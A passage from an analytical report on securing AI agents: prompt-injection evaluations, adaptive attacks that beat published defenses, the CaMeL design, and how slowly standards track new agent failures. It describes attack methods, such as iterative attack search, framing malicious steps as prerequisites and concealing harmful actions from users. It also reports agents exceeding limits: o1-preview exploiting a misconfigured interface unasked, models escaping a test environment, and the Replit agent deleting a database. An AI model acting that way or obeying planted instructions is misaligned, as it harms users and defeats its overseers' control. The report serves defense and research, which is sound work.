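The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether organizations that follow these standards are safer than others. The experts assessed only a third of the issues, and an issue is a weakness that may never lead to a breach. The researchers also assumed that organizations use the standards literally as checklists. Compliance experts told them that this is common, but many organizations do more. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how providers of essential services add their own measures to fill gaps in the mandatory programs. This extra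 work makes figures like the insurance data harder to interpret, because a certified firm's good record may partly reflect measures that aren't on the checklist.

### Threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command

In the best-known field study of threat modeling, *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced it at New York City Cyber Command, the city's main digital defense organization. They noted that nobody had systematically evaluated a threat modeling technique in a real enterprise before.

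In one study, 25 staff members trained for less than two hours in Center of Gravity analysis, a method from military planning. People using it identify what their organization most depends on, then work out what an attacker could exploit to disrupt it. A month later, 20 of the 25 were still using the method in their daily work.

The staff came up with 147 different mitigation strategies, and Cyber Command put some of them into practice. Stevens reports the results over 120 days:

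- the new measures blocked 541 unique intrusion attempts, or about four and a half a day;
- they blocked the hijacking of five privileged accounts;
- staff found and fixed three vulnerabilities in public web servers.

These results are encouraging for such a short training course, but there was no control group, so Cyber Command might have blocked some of the 541 attempts without the training. The number of blocked attempts also doesn't show how many others succeeded. Stevens acknowledges that the study didn't compare the method with any other, that the setting may not have been representative, and that participants may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted.

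The measures were fairly conventional. They included securing accounts and improving security sensor coverage, and SP 800-53 has controls for both. Threat modeling seems to have helped the staff decide where those measures were most needed.

### Why a defense can pass a fixed test and fail in use

Tests of agents measure only how often an attacker can get an agent to carry out planted instructions. An influential early example was a US government test from January 2025, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by CAISI, the center within NIST that evaluates AI models.

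CAISI tested agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to planted instructions. It used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an agent comes across such instructions while doing ordinary work like handling email. AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the user tasks to design new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for the final test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, which they weren't designed for.

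The agent was equally vulnerable in both tests. The 11% measured how well the model handled attacks written for older systems. A fixed test covers a small sample of possible wordings, and developers can adjust a defense until it handles that sample. A real attacker can study the defense and search for a wording it misses.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed how general this problem is. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among them. They took 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and attacked them with a loop of four steps:

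1. propose some attack texts;
2. score how close each one comes to success;
3. select the best;
4. use the results to write better ones, and repeat.

Researchers tested a set of defenses with several automated adaptive attacks and a competition for human attackers. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

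One of the 12 was Spotlighting, which uses special markers to help the model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defenses of this kind. An automated search for attacks raised the rate above 95%, and human attackers found 265 texts that beat Spotlighting. Another defense repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. One successful attack described the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task. Repeating the request didn't help, because the model followed those steps as part of carrying it out.

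Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. They were testing whether the defenses could fail, not how much an attack would cost, so their results don't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed.

Spotlighting also does poorly in a more recent fixed test, which suggests that it is weak against unfamiliar kinds of attack as well as persistent attackers. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) covers attacks that tamper with the agent's existing task instead of ordering it to do something else. Spotlighting reduced their success from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made no difference on Kimi K2.5.

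### Results from 2026

Public competitions are one way to avoid the problem of fixed tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user. In one type of scenario, the attacker had to get a coding agent to insert a backdoor when the user had asked it to fix a bug.

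The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were lower for coding agents (2.5%) than for agents using other tools (4.8%). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants hijacked every model at least once. But unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

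The competition also showed that a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The organizers collected successful attacks and tried them on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have measured a 0% success rate, even though participants had beaten it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

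Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models resist injection much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running this model failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injection seldom worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

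*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most demanding recent test. It used AI agents as the attackers, with sixteen agents in eight teams of two working on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each could try 20 texts on the target, for up to 320 tries per scenario. Their goal was to get the target to make one specific tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs when the user had asked it to book a tutoring session.

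Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, resisted attack in 87 of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after all 320. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted attack in only one. Yet fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition had worked on recent Gemini models.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from weaker Gemini models in every scenario for 150 tries, but it lost 13 scenarios when the attackers were copies of itself. A developer who tests an agent with last year's attacking model could therefore conclude that the agent is secure when a better attacker would get through.

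These figures overstate the danger in some respects. The target actions were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them than a request to publish a password. The researchers had also switched off Google's defenses outside the model. In a separate test with those defenses on and openly malicious goals, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much weaker model, succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios. However, the attackers in that test had only 25 tries, so the result doesn't show how much the outside defenses contributed.

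### What happens over repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because planting text takes little effort. If attempts are independent, each planted instruction has a 1% chance of working on the coding agent, and a stranger posts 500 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. The table compares three test results with what the formula would predict.

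| Test | Success per attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 attempts | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 attempts | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition | 0.5% | 35% of scenarios after about 324 attempts each | About 80% |

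The first row is from CAISI's test. The second is from Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 as reported by VentureBeat, which adds that safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. The third divides the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 evenly among 37 scenarios. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, so its prediction is approximate.

The formula predicts too much success in all three cases because it uses an average success rate, while some tasks are easy to hijack and others almost impossible. If one agent in 100 obeys every planted instruction and the other 99 obey none, the average success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 500 attempts on a randomly chosen agent succeeds is also only 1%. Opus 4.6's results differed between scenarios in this way, and the same kind of attack failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment.

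Attackers succeed at a higher rate as they learn. In the Google DeepMind test, they beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. At a constant rate, they would have beaten it in about 26 within 320 tries (100 × (1 − 0.87^(320/150))). With only 100 scenarios, chance could explain some of the gap. Still, differences between scenarios should have slowed the attackers down, because they tend to beat the easy ones first.

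Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone might need 200 attempts to find a text that works, but only two to use it successfully. An attacker who can rent the same model and build a similar agent can also do the search in private. The company would then see one or two odd bug reports instead of 500, so limiting how many issues a stranger can post would give little protection. But the attacker's copy won't match the company's agent exactly, so the text should be less reliable there.

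A defender can also break the pattern by noticing failed attempts and blocking their source. The most useful figure for a company choosing a model is therefore the share of realistic scenarios in which a capable attacker can succeed within a stated number of tries.

### Designs that restrict what the agent can do

Some designs derived from a threat model assume that planted instructions will sometimes work and limit the consequences. CaMeL, the design by Debenedetti and colleagues mentioned earlier, is one for which measurements exist. It works as follows:

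1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program, which sets out the tool calls to make.
2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second model reads the text and returns the detail. This second model has no tools.
4. Before every tool call, the software checks the origin of the data against a policy.

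A planted instruction can make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

The proof covers any text an attacker might write, so 500 attempts at a forbidden action are no more likely to succeed than one. It assumes that the policy is right and the software has no bugs. Meeting those conditions is ordinary engineering, and people can check them without guessing what an attacker will write next.

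CaMeL still allows corrupted summaries, as mentioned earlier, and indirect leaks of information. For example, if the program visits a website only when a private value is above some limit, the website's owner learns something about that value. CaMeL may also reduce usefulness more in practice than it does on AgentDojo, whose tasks are short and simple. A program written in advance suits a request such as "send Bob the notes from Monday's meeting", but it suits the coding agent less well, because the agent's next step depends on what the bug report describes.

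Splitting the coding agent's work into two sessions gives a similar guarantee for the deployment credential. If the attempts are independent, the 500 planted instructions would still have a 99.3% chance of hijacking the session that reads bug reports, but they couldn't reach the credential. The company would still depend on the human reviewer to catch a malicious fix, and nobody has measured how reliably reviewers catch them. The reviewer would also have to spend time on every release.

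Both research teams behind the large 2026 tests favor adding protections of this kind. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defenses perhaps shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone. Better models are still worth having, because many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it reads, and no simple policy can rule out every bad action.

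### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have directly compared agents secured with checklists to agents secured through threat modeling. The results for CaMeL support its design, but they don't show that teams who do threat modeling will arrive at it. In the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, a framework based on STRIDE missed prompt injection. A team could also reach a design similar to CaMeL's by carefully applying the checklist control on information flow.

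OWASP's 2023 list recommended marking outside text as untrusted, and adaptive attacks have since defeated Spotlighting, a defense built on much the same idea. The list also recommended limiting what the model can reach, which still works however cleverly an attacker writes. Spotlighting's failure therefore doesn't show that checklists as a whole are ineffective, but the list gives readers no way to tell which of the two recommendations will keep working.

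In a fair trial, many teams would secure the same agent using randomly assigned methods, and the same skilled attackers would test every result. Researchers would also have to measure how much useful work each agent could still do, since a team could prevent attacks by disabling everything. Such a trial would be expensive. If attackers could break 40% of the checklist-secured agents and 20% of the others, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

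The two groups would also be hard to keep distinct, because threat modelers consult lists and SP 800-53 includes threat modeling as an option. A more practical trial would recruit teams that already follow OWASP's list for agents and give half of them a short course in threat modeling, like the one in New York.

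## How long guidance takes to catch up with a new agent failure

OWASP's 2023 list did not mention attacks on agent memory, so a team that followed it in 2024 had no warning of them. How long the gap lasts depends on the failure and the kind of document. Risk lists have usually named a new attack within a year of its first public demonstration. Governments have taken longer, and SP 800-53 still has no entry naming any of the five failures below.

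### Five failures and their dates

In the table, the figures in parentheses are months since the first public demonstration of each failure. A "specific safeguard" is advice written for that failure that a developer could put into practice.

| Failure | First public demonstration | First serious incident | First risk list or attack catalog | First government guidance | First specific safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
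| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | Unclear | August 2023, OWASP (6) | January 2024, NIST (11) | August 2023, OWASP (6) |
| Instructions that spread between AI systems | March 2024 | None clearly documented | November 2024, OWASP (8) | March 2025, NIST (12) | 2026, six-agency guide, partial (21 or more) |
| False entries in agent memory | May 2024 | None clearly documented | February 2025, OWASP (9) | 2026, six-agency guide (19 or more) | February 2025, OWASP (9) |
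| Instructions in tool descriptions | April 2025 | None clearly documented | December 2025, OWASP (8) | Unclear | December 2025, OWASP (8) |
| Uninstructed actions | September 2024 | July 2025, Replit | August 2023, OWASP (13 months earlier) | 2026, six-agency guide (15 or more) | October 2026, US agencies (25) |

The starting dates come from the researchers' own publications. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that text on a web page could take over an AI assistant. A year later, another team built a worm that spread between AI email assistants in a laboratory. Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT in May 2024, before the similar attack on Gemini. Invariant Labs published the attack through tool descriptions in April 2025.

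For uninstructed actions, the table uses a test that OpenAI reported in September 2024. Its model o1-preview was asked to break into a simulated computer, but the computer had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test and, without being told to, used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI considered the episode harmless.

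OWASP took six to nine months to name each of the four attacks. It described the conditions for uninstructed actions before they were demonstrated, because its entry on excessive agency covers agents with too much power, regardless of why they misuse it. An entry about a dangerous condition can cover failures nobody has seen yet, but OWASP can't write an entry about a technique until someone discovers it.

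MITRE was slower than OWASP on all four attacks. The ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) gives a creation date for each technique. The entry for indirect prompt injection dates from October 25, 2023, the one for self-replicating prompts from March 12, 2025, and the one for poisoned agent tools from March 30, 2026, almost exactly a year after Invariant Labs' publication. In July 2026 MITRE split the poisoned tools entry into three, for tools with poisoned descriptions, code and results.

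Several of the dates are uncertain:

- Someone may have demonstrated an attack earlier without attracting notice, which would make the true interval longer.
- MITRE's creation dates can be weeks off. Its release notes include prompt injections triggered by a user's action among the new techniques of September 2025, but the data file dates that entry November 4.
- The Canadian announcement of the six-agency guide, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, has no publication date. The guide refers readers to OWASP's December 2025 list, so it can't be older than that.
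- The first serious incident depends on what counts as serious. EchoLeak had no known victims. MITRE rates indirect prompt injection as "demonstrated", one step below "realized" (used in real attacks). But it rates theft through an agent's tools as realized, and such thefts can begin with an injection, so the first rating may be out of date.

In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported a malicious email tool that secretly copied users' messages to an attacker. This is the nearest real case to an attack through poisoned tool descriptions, but the harm came from the tool's code, so it is evidence only of poisoned tools in general.

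The intervals also understate the delay in one way, because the table includes only failures that guidance has at least partly caught up with. An attack that researchers demonstrated in 2024 but every list still omits would have a longer interval than any attack here, but someone compiling a table is unlikely to notice it.

A new attack also takes time to move from specialist documents into the ones most security teams use. MITRE's main catalog, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. It added prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents in version 20, dated October 13, 2026, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). By then, ATLAS had included prompt injection for almost three years and theft through agents' tools for just over a year. A team that knew only ATT&CK, with its 227 techniques for business networks, would have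 had no entry for the poisoned bug report until version 20.

### How often each series changes

| Series | Recent versions | Time between versions | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Revision 4, April 2013; Revision 5, September 2020; release 5.2.0, August 2025 | Over seven years between revisions; 21 months between the last two small releases | US federal agencies |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | January 2024; March 2025; draft, November 2026 | 14 months, then 20 to the next draft | Nobody |
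| OWASP's language-model list | August 2023; November 2024; August 2026 | 15 months, then 21 | Nobody |
| MITRE ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025; now monthly | About three months on average, now one | Nobody |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Specification, April 2025; European standard, around the end of 2025 | About eight months | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it |

The year in an OWASP list's title is a poor guide to the list's age. The 2025 list came out on November 17, 2024, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025), and the 2026 list on August 3, 2026, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A team using the 2025 list in July 2026 was therefore relying on 20-month-old guidance, although OWASP had filled part of the gap in the meantime with separate documents on agents.

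MITRE has become much faster at updating ATLAS. The longest gap between updates was seven months, from March to October 2024. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE adopted monthly releases to get updates to users sooner and created a rapid-response report for major incidents. MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw on February 9, 2026, within weeks of the agent's sudden rise in popularity.

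NIST can change SP 800-53 quickly when it has to. An executive order of June 6, 2025 gave NIST until early September to add guidance on software patches, and NIST issued release 5.2.0 after 82 days. It proposed the agent overlays on August 14, 2025. On December 2, 2026, 475 days later, its project page listed an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. The patching release was much smaller, with only three new entries, but it also had a legal deadline, which the overlays don't appear to have.

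The European example took an intermediate time, about 19 months. The British government asked for views on a code of practice for AI security in May 2024 and published the code in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April and, after national standards bodies approved it, into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The Model Context Protocol, which now connects many agents to their tools, appeared six months into this process.

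### The 2026 draft of NIST's taxonomy

On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, by Vassilev, Oprea and three colleagues. Comments are due by December 18. The March 2025 edition covers predictive and generative AI, as CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* describes, and has only a short section on agents. The new edition focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, according to NIST's announcement (2026).

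The draft also adds a separate index of attacks on agents, which other documents depend on. In the outline for the first overlay, NIST (2026) describes building each overlay by taking attacks from the taxonomy and matching them with controls from SP 800-53. The 2025 edition has few agent attacks to match, so an agent overlay based on it would have included little about memory or tool descriptions. With the new index, an overlay can cite agent attacks individually.

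That may be one reason the agent overlay comes last, though NIST hasn't said so. It also suggests the overlay will take a while longer. NIST still has to read the comments and publish the final taxonomy, and any attack it renames or moves would need a new match in the overlay.

The announcement doesn't list the individual attacks. The draft is a taxonomy, which helps people name attacks and find mitigations but doesn't require anyone to adopt those mitigations. A company with a coding agent could use it now to check its threat model, but an assessor working from SP 800-53 would still have no new requirement to test.

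### Where the time goes

NIST gathers evidence before it writes guidance. Its request for information on agent security was open for 60 days, from January 8 to March 9, 2026. It asked basic questions, such as which threats are unique to agents and how they have changed over time. CAISI had published its test of agent hijacking a year earlier, so NIST already had evidence of one serious problem. But to write guidance for thousands of organizations, NIST also needs to know which defenses they use and how well they work.

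OWASP has also started to gather more evidence. Its 2026 ranking draws on thousands of incidents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), and places excessive agency third, up from eighth in 2023 and sixth in 2025. Incident data makes a ranking more credible, but it can't identify a danger before someone has been harmed. A list based only on incidents would have omitted most of the attacks in the first table when they were new.

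Formal public comment periods are short compared with the overall delay. The draft taxonomy, which came about 20 months after the previous edition, is open for comment for 39 days. NIST allowed 36 days for early comments on its overlay outline, until February 13, 2026. On December 2, 292 days after that deadline, the project page still had no draft.

OWASP published its first long list of agent threats in February 2025, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, but the ranked list of ten, which went through public comment and expert review, took until December. Contributors to a top ten have to agree on what to leave out, which takes longer than collecting everyone's concerns in a list with no fixed length.

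Companies have more reason to contest the wording of guidance when it has legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonized standard (one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's official journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. OWASP can publish sooner because its lists don't expose anyone to fines.

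New guidance must also fit with older documents. NIST has proposed mapping SP 800-53 to two of its other publications for AI developers, "resources pending". MITRE faces similar work with D3FEND, its catalog of defenses. D3FEND links attacks to defenses through the things both affect, such as files and processes. In August 2026, its entry for MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, the technique that includes false memories, had no such links, so readers could not follow them from the attack to a defense.

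Much of the overlays' delay seems to come from the work of producing them. NIST planned a workshop for the last quarter of 2025 but held it on January 14, 2026. A 43-day US government shutdown in autumn 2025 probably contributed. NIST then intended to issue the first two drafts by the end of June 2026, but by December it was five months late. It plans to finish all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources".

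There are also few people qualified to work on this guidance. Apostol Vassilev of NIST is the first author of both editions of the taxonomy, helped present the overlay project and sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's agent list. His involvement should make the documents more consistent, but it also means he has to divide his time among several of them.

Revisions to older guidance face similar delays. NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and published the findings in November. It has not yet updated SP 800-61 for such incidents, although it finished a full revision of that guide in April 2025.

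NIST, NSA and CISA moved much faster on the October 2026 practices for uninstructed actions, publishing them about 87 days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Making the practices voluntary probably helped. The agencies also labeled the document version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. But the guidance came 15 months after the Replit incident, so the speed may be due more to alarm over the summer's escapes than to a better process.

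### The case for slowness

The main argument for waiting to issue guidance is that an early rule can make a bad idea standard practice. In 2003 NIST published password advice that encouraged organizations to require special characters and regular changes. People responded with predictable variations, such as adding a digit and raising it by one each time. NIST dropped both recommendations in 2017, and the person who wrote the original advice said he regretted much of it.

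Something similar could easily have happened with OWASP's 2023 advice to mark outside text as untrusted. If NIST had made that a requirement, companies would have spent two years building and documenting the markers before Nasr and colleagues defeated Spotlighting, a defense that uses them. Meanwhile, assessors would have accepted the markers as protection against injection, and a company might have felt less need to take the credential away from its coding agent.

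MITRE's revisions also show how unsettled the subject is. In 2023 ATLAS had a technique called "LLM Plugin Compromise", which MITRE renamed "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. The ATLAS entry on poisoned tools lasted four months before MITRE divided it. Changes like these cause little trouble in a reference work but would be disruptive in a set of requirements.

Organizations that must comply have more work each time the rules change. If NIST revised just 2% of the 287 entries in the moderate baseline every month, a company would have to re-examine about 69 in a year, or nearly a quarter of the baseline. It would have to update its records, train staff and pay assessors, and might have less time to fix actual weaknesses. Contracts that refer to a particular version would also need changing.

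Guidance that hasn't changed is often still good. In late November 2026, CISA warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* that attackers were using AI agents to break into American government and infrastructure networks. CISA found that the agents made attackers faster but did not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploited. It recommended established measures such as patching promptly, strong authentication and least privilege. This finding supports leaving those controls unchanged, but only for attacks on conventional systems. It provides little evidence about attacks on agents themselves, which have weaknesses that conventional systems lack.

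These arguments are strongest for binding requirements about particular techniques and much weaker as a defense of slow corrections. NIST's bad password advice did lasting damage partly because it stood for 14 years. In June 2025 NIST noted an error in the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) and left it for a future update or revision. The error was in the opening pages and probably harmed nobody, but a mistaken safeguard could have gone uncorrected just as long. NIST has become more open to frequent revision, at least for AI systems. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof that it said supports moving to a security model of continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026).

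There is also little reason to delay guidance that would only mention a danger. In 2024, NIST could have added a sentence about planted instructions to the explanatory text of the input validation control. The requirement itself would have stayed the same, so no company would have failed an assessment because of the addition.

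## Ways to keep guidance current as agents become more capable

An organization can adopt a new sentence of explanation with little effort, but a changed requirement creates work for its staff and assessors. Guidance writers can limit that work by separating advice that stays sound for decades from details that may be wrong within a year.

### What ages slowly and what ages fast

Advice tends to stay useful longer when it doesn't depend on how an attacker gets in. Limiting authority would have protected the billing file in the case Norm Hardy described in 1988, and it protects the coding agent's deployment credential today. The advice to separate duties and keep actions reversible has lasted just as well. Until practices and standards for agents mature, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to prioritize "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over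 efficiency gains", which is sensible whatever attacks appear in the meantime.

Other content depends on particular products or on what attackers can currently do.

| Content | Example | What makes it obsolete | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Give an agent only the access its task needs | Very little, though the wording may assume a human user | Control catalog |
| Technique name | "LLM Plugin Compromise", which MITRE later renamed | New products, or a better understanding of the attack | Attack catalog |
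| Product setting | Which tools an assistant may use without asking | The next version of the product | Supplier's instructions |
| Deadline | Install urgent security updates within 15 days | Faster attackers | Overlay, or a blank in the control |
| Assumed attacker speed | An intruder needs days to spread through a network | Automation | A dated note beside the deadline |

Assumptions about speed are the easiest to overlook because authors seldom write them down. For example, whoever chose a 15-day deadline had some idea of how long attackers take, but readers see only the deadline and not the assumption behind it.

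### When only the attacker's speed changes

A good example is CISA's alert of November 30, 2026 on "agentic offensive frameworks", such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which language-model agents automate stages of an attack. CISA found that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or targets.

Most of the recommended controls are therefore familiar, but some now have to work faster. CISA tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity and to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". If an intruder needs days to spread, a technician can wait an hour for permission to disconnect a server. In the attacks that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed, the intruder could reach many more systems in that hour. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of six agents,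 one coordinating and five doing the work, that compromised large numbers of systems within hours. It used the first machine it breached to reach others that weren't directly connected to the internet.

SI-2, the SP 800-53 control on fixing flaws, requires organizations to install security updates within a period they choose, so the period can shrink without a change to the control. CISA shortened the period for federal agencies in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, explaining that AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and attacks on unpatched systems (CISA, 2026). The software company Automox gives the old limits as 15 days for flaws in internet-facing systems and roughly two weeks for flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The new limit for the most dangerous flaws is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal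 Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*.

Suppose attackers need ten days to exploit a newly patched flaw. A 15-day deadline leaves a system exposed for up to five days, and the new three-day deadline leaves no gap. If attackers need only one day, the system is exposed for up to 14 days under the 15-day deadline and up to two days under the three-day one. Even the new deadline would then be too long, although the advice to install patches would still be sound.

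CISA's evidence is about agents that attack conventional systems, but the same reasoning applies when an agent is the target. Suppose the company's response plan allows 24 hours to revoke a leaked deployment credential. That may have been reasonable when a person had to notice the credential on the public issue page. An attacker's agent can check the page every minute, so the company would need a program that revokes the credential as soon as it appears in a comment.

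### Stable documents with faster-changing parts

NIST's planned overlays follow this division, with SP 800-53 as the stable part. NIST has also applied it to incident response. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current edition of SP 800-61, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) write that response details change too often and vary too much for "a single static publication". This edition, the first since August 2012, keeps the general recommendations and moves the links to detailed resources to NIST's *Incident Response* web page, which NIST can change without publishing a new edition.

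CISA issued a binding directive and separate implementation guidance, which it intends to update on a rolling basis, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA can therefore revise the instructions as agencies run into problems, while the duty and its deadlines remain legally binding.

Agencies can also speed up binding rules if the text is already written. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that it was moving the deadline for cloud providers to follow its new vulnerability rules from June 1, 2027, to December 7, 2026. It had first proposed the rules in August 2025 and had run an open trial from February to May, so it mainly had to change the dates.

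One of FedRAMP's additions also shows how to write an assumption that stays useful over time. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw. A list of flaws that attackers can exploit automatically would need constant revision, and whenever it fell behind, it would omit some that they already could.

Layered guidance takes more work to maintain, because somebody has to keep the layers consistent and assessors must know which version of each applied at a given time. It also fails if nobody writes the layer meant to be updated quickly, as NIST's delay with the agent overlays shows. Publishing guidance on a web page is faster, but the page can change without public comment and is hard to cite in a contract.

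### Machine-readable controls

Even after new guidance comes out, an organization has to work out what changed and which of its systems are affected. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of file formats that lets software do part of this work:

1. A catalog file gives every control an identifier and marks the blanks that organizations fill in. NIST publishes SP 800-53 in this form.
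2. A profile file selects controls from the catalog, fills in some of the blanks and can add text. A baseline is a profile, and an overlay can be one too.
3. The company's security plan, also a file, refers to the profile and describes how the company carries out each control.
4. When NIST publishes a new profile, software compares it with the old one and lists the parts of the plan that need attention.

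For instance, an agent overlay might shorten the interval for reviewing privileges under AC-6(7) from a year to three months. The company could then list every agent whose plan still has the longer interval within minutes. With a printed catalog, an employee would have to find the change and then search each plan. In July 2024, the White House budget office gave US agencies two years to have tools that can read and produce the format.

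To use OSCAL, a company has to convert its plans and buy or build the software, which is a lot to ask of a firm with one agent. The descriptions in the files are ordinary prose, so software can confirm that the plan has an entry for AC-6 but can't check whether the coding agent's sessions are separate. OSCAL also speeds up only the last stage, after the guidance is finished, and the dates in the previous section suggest that most of the delay comes earlier.

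### Reports of incidents and near-misses

Incident reports are the most direct way to find out that guidance has failed. NIST has started to collect views on how to handle AI incidents. According to its bulletin on Internal Report 8621, more than 400 people attended the May 2026 workshop described in the report. They discussed attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The report's areas for future work include updating SP 800-61, creating resources for model developers, and improving evidence collection.

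NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, divide the initial work into two streams. One updates existing response practices for attacks on AI. The other produces recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. The split makes sense because responders who assume an intruder will waste time looking for one when an agent has malfunctioned. But the emphasis on national security could leave a company like Jason Lemkin's, whose agent deleted its database, with little specific help.

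Reports don't change guidance unless somebody has to act on them, and neither the bulletin nor the slides assign anyone that duty. A workable rule would be to review a control whenever an organization implemented it properly but an agent still failed in a way it should have prevented. If the organization ignored the control, the guidance may not need to change. Applying this rule requires reports that record not only the damage but also which safeguards were in place and whether they worked.

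Near-misses serve the same purpose, because they reveal weak controls before anyone is hurt. In 2020, a security company's own product blocked an intrusion through its SolarWinds server. Spies had secretly altered the network-management software on that server. The company traced the intrusion to the server but didn't investigate deeply enough to find the alteration, and thousands of other organizations were running the same altered software.

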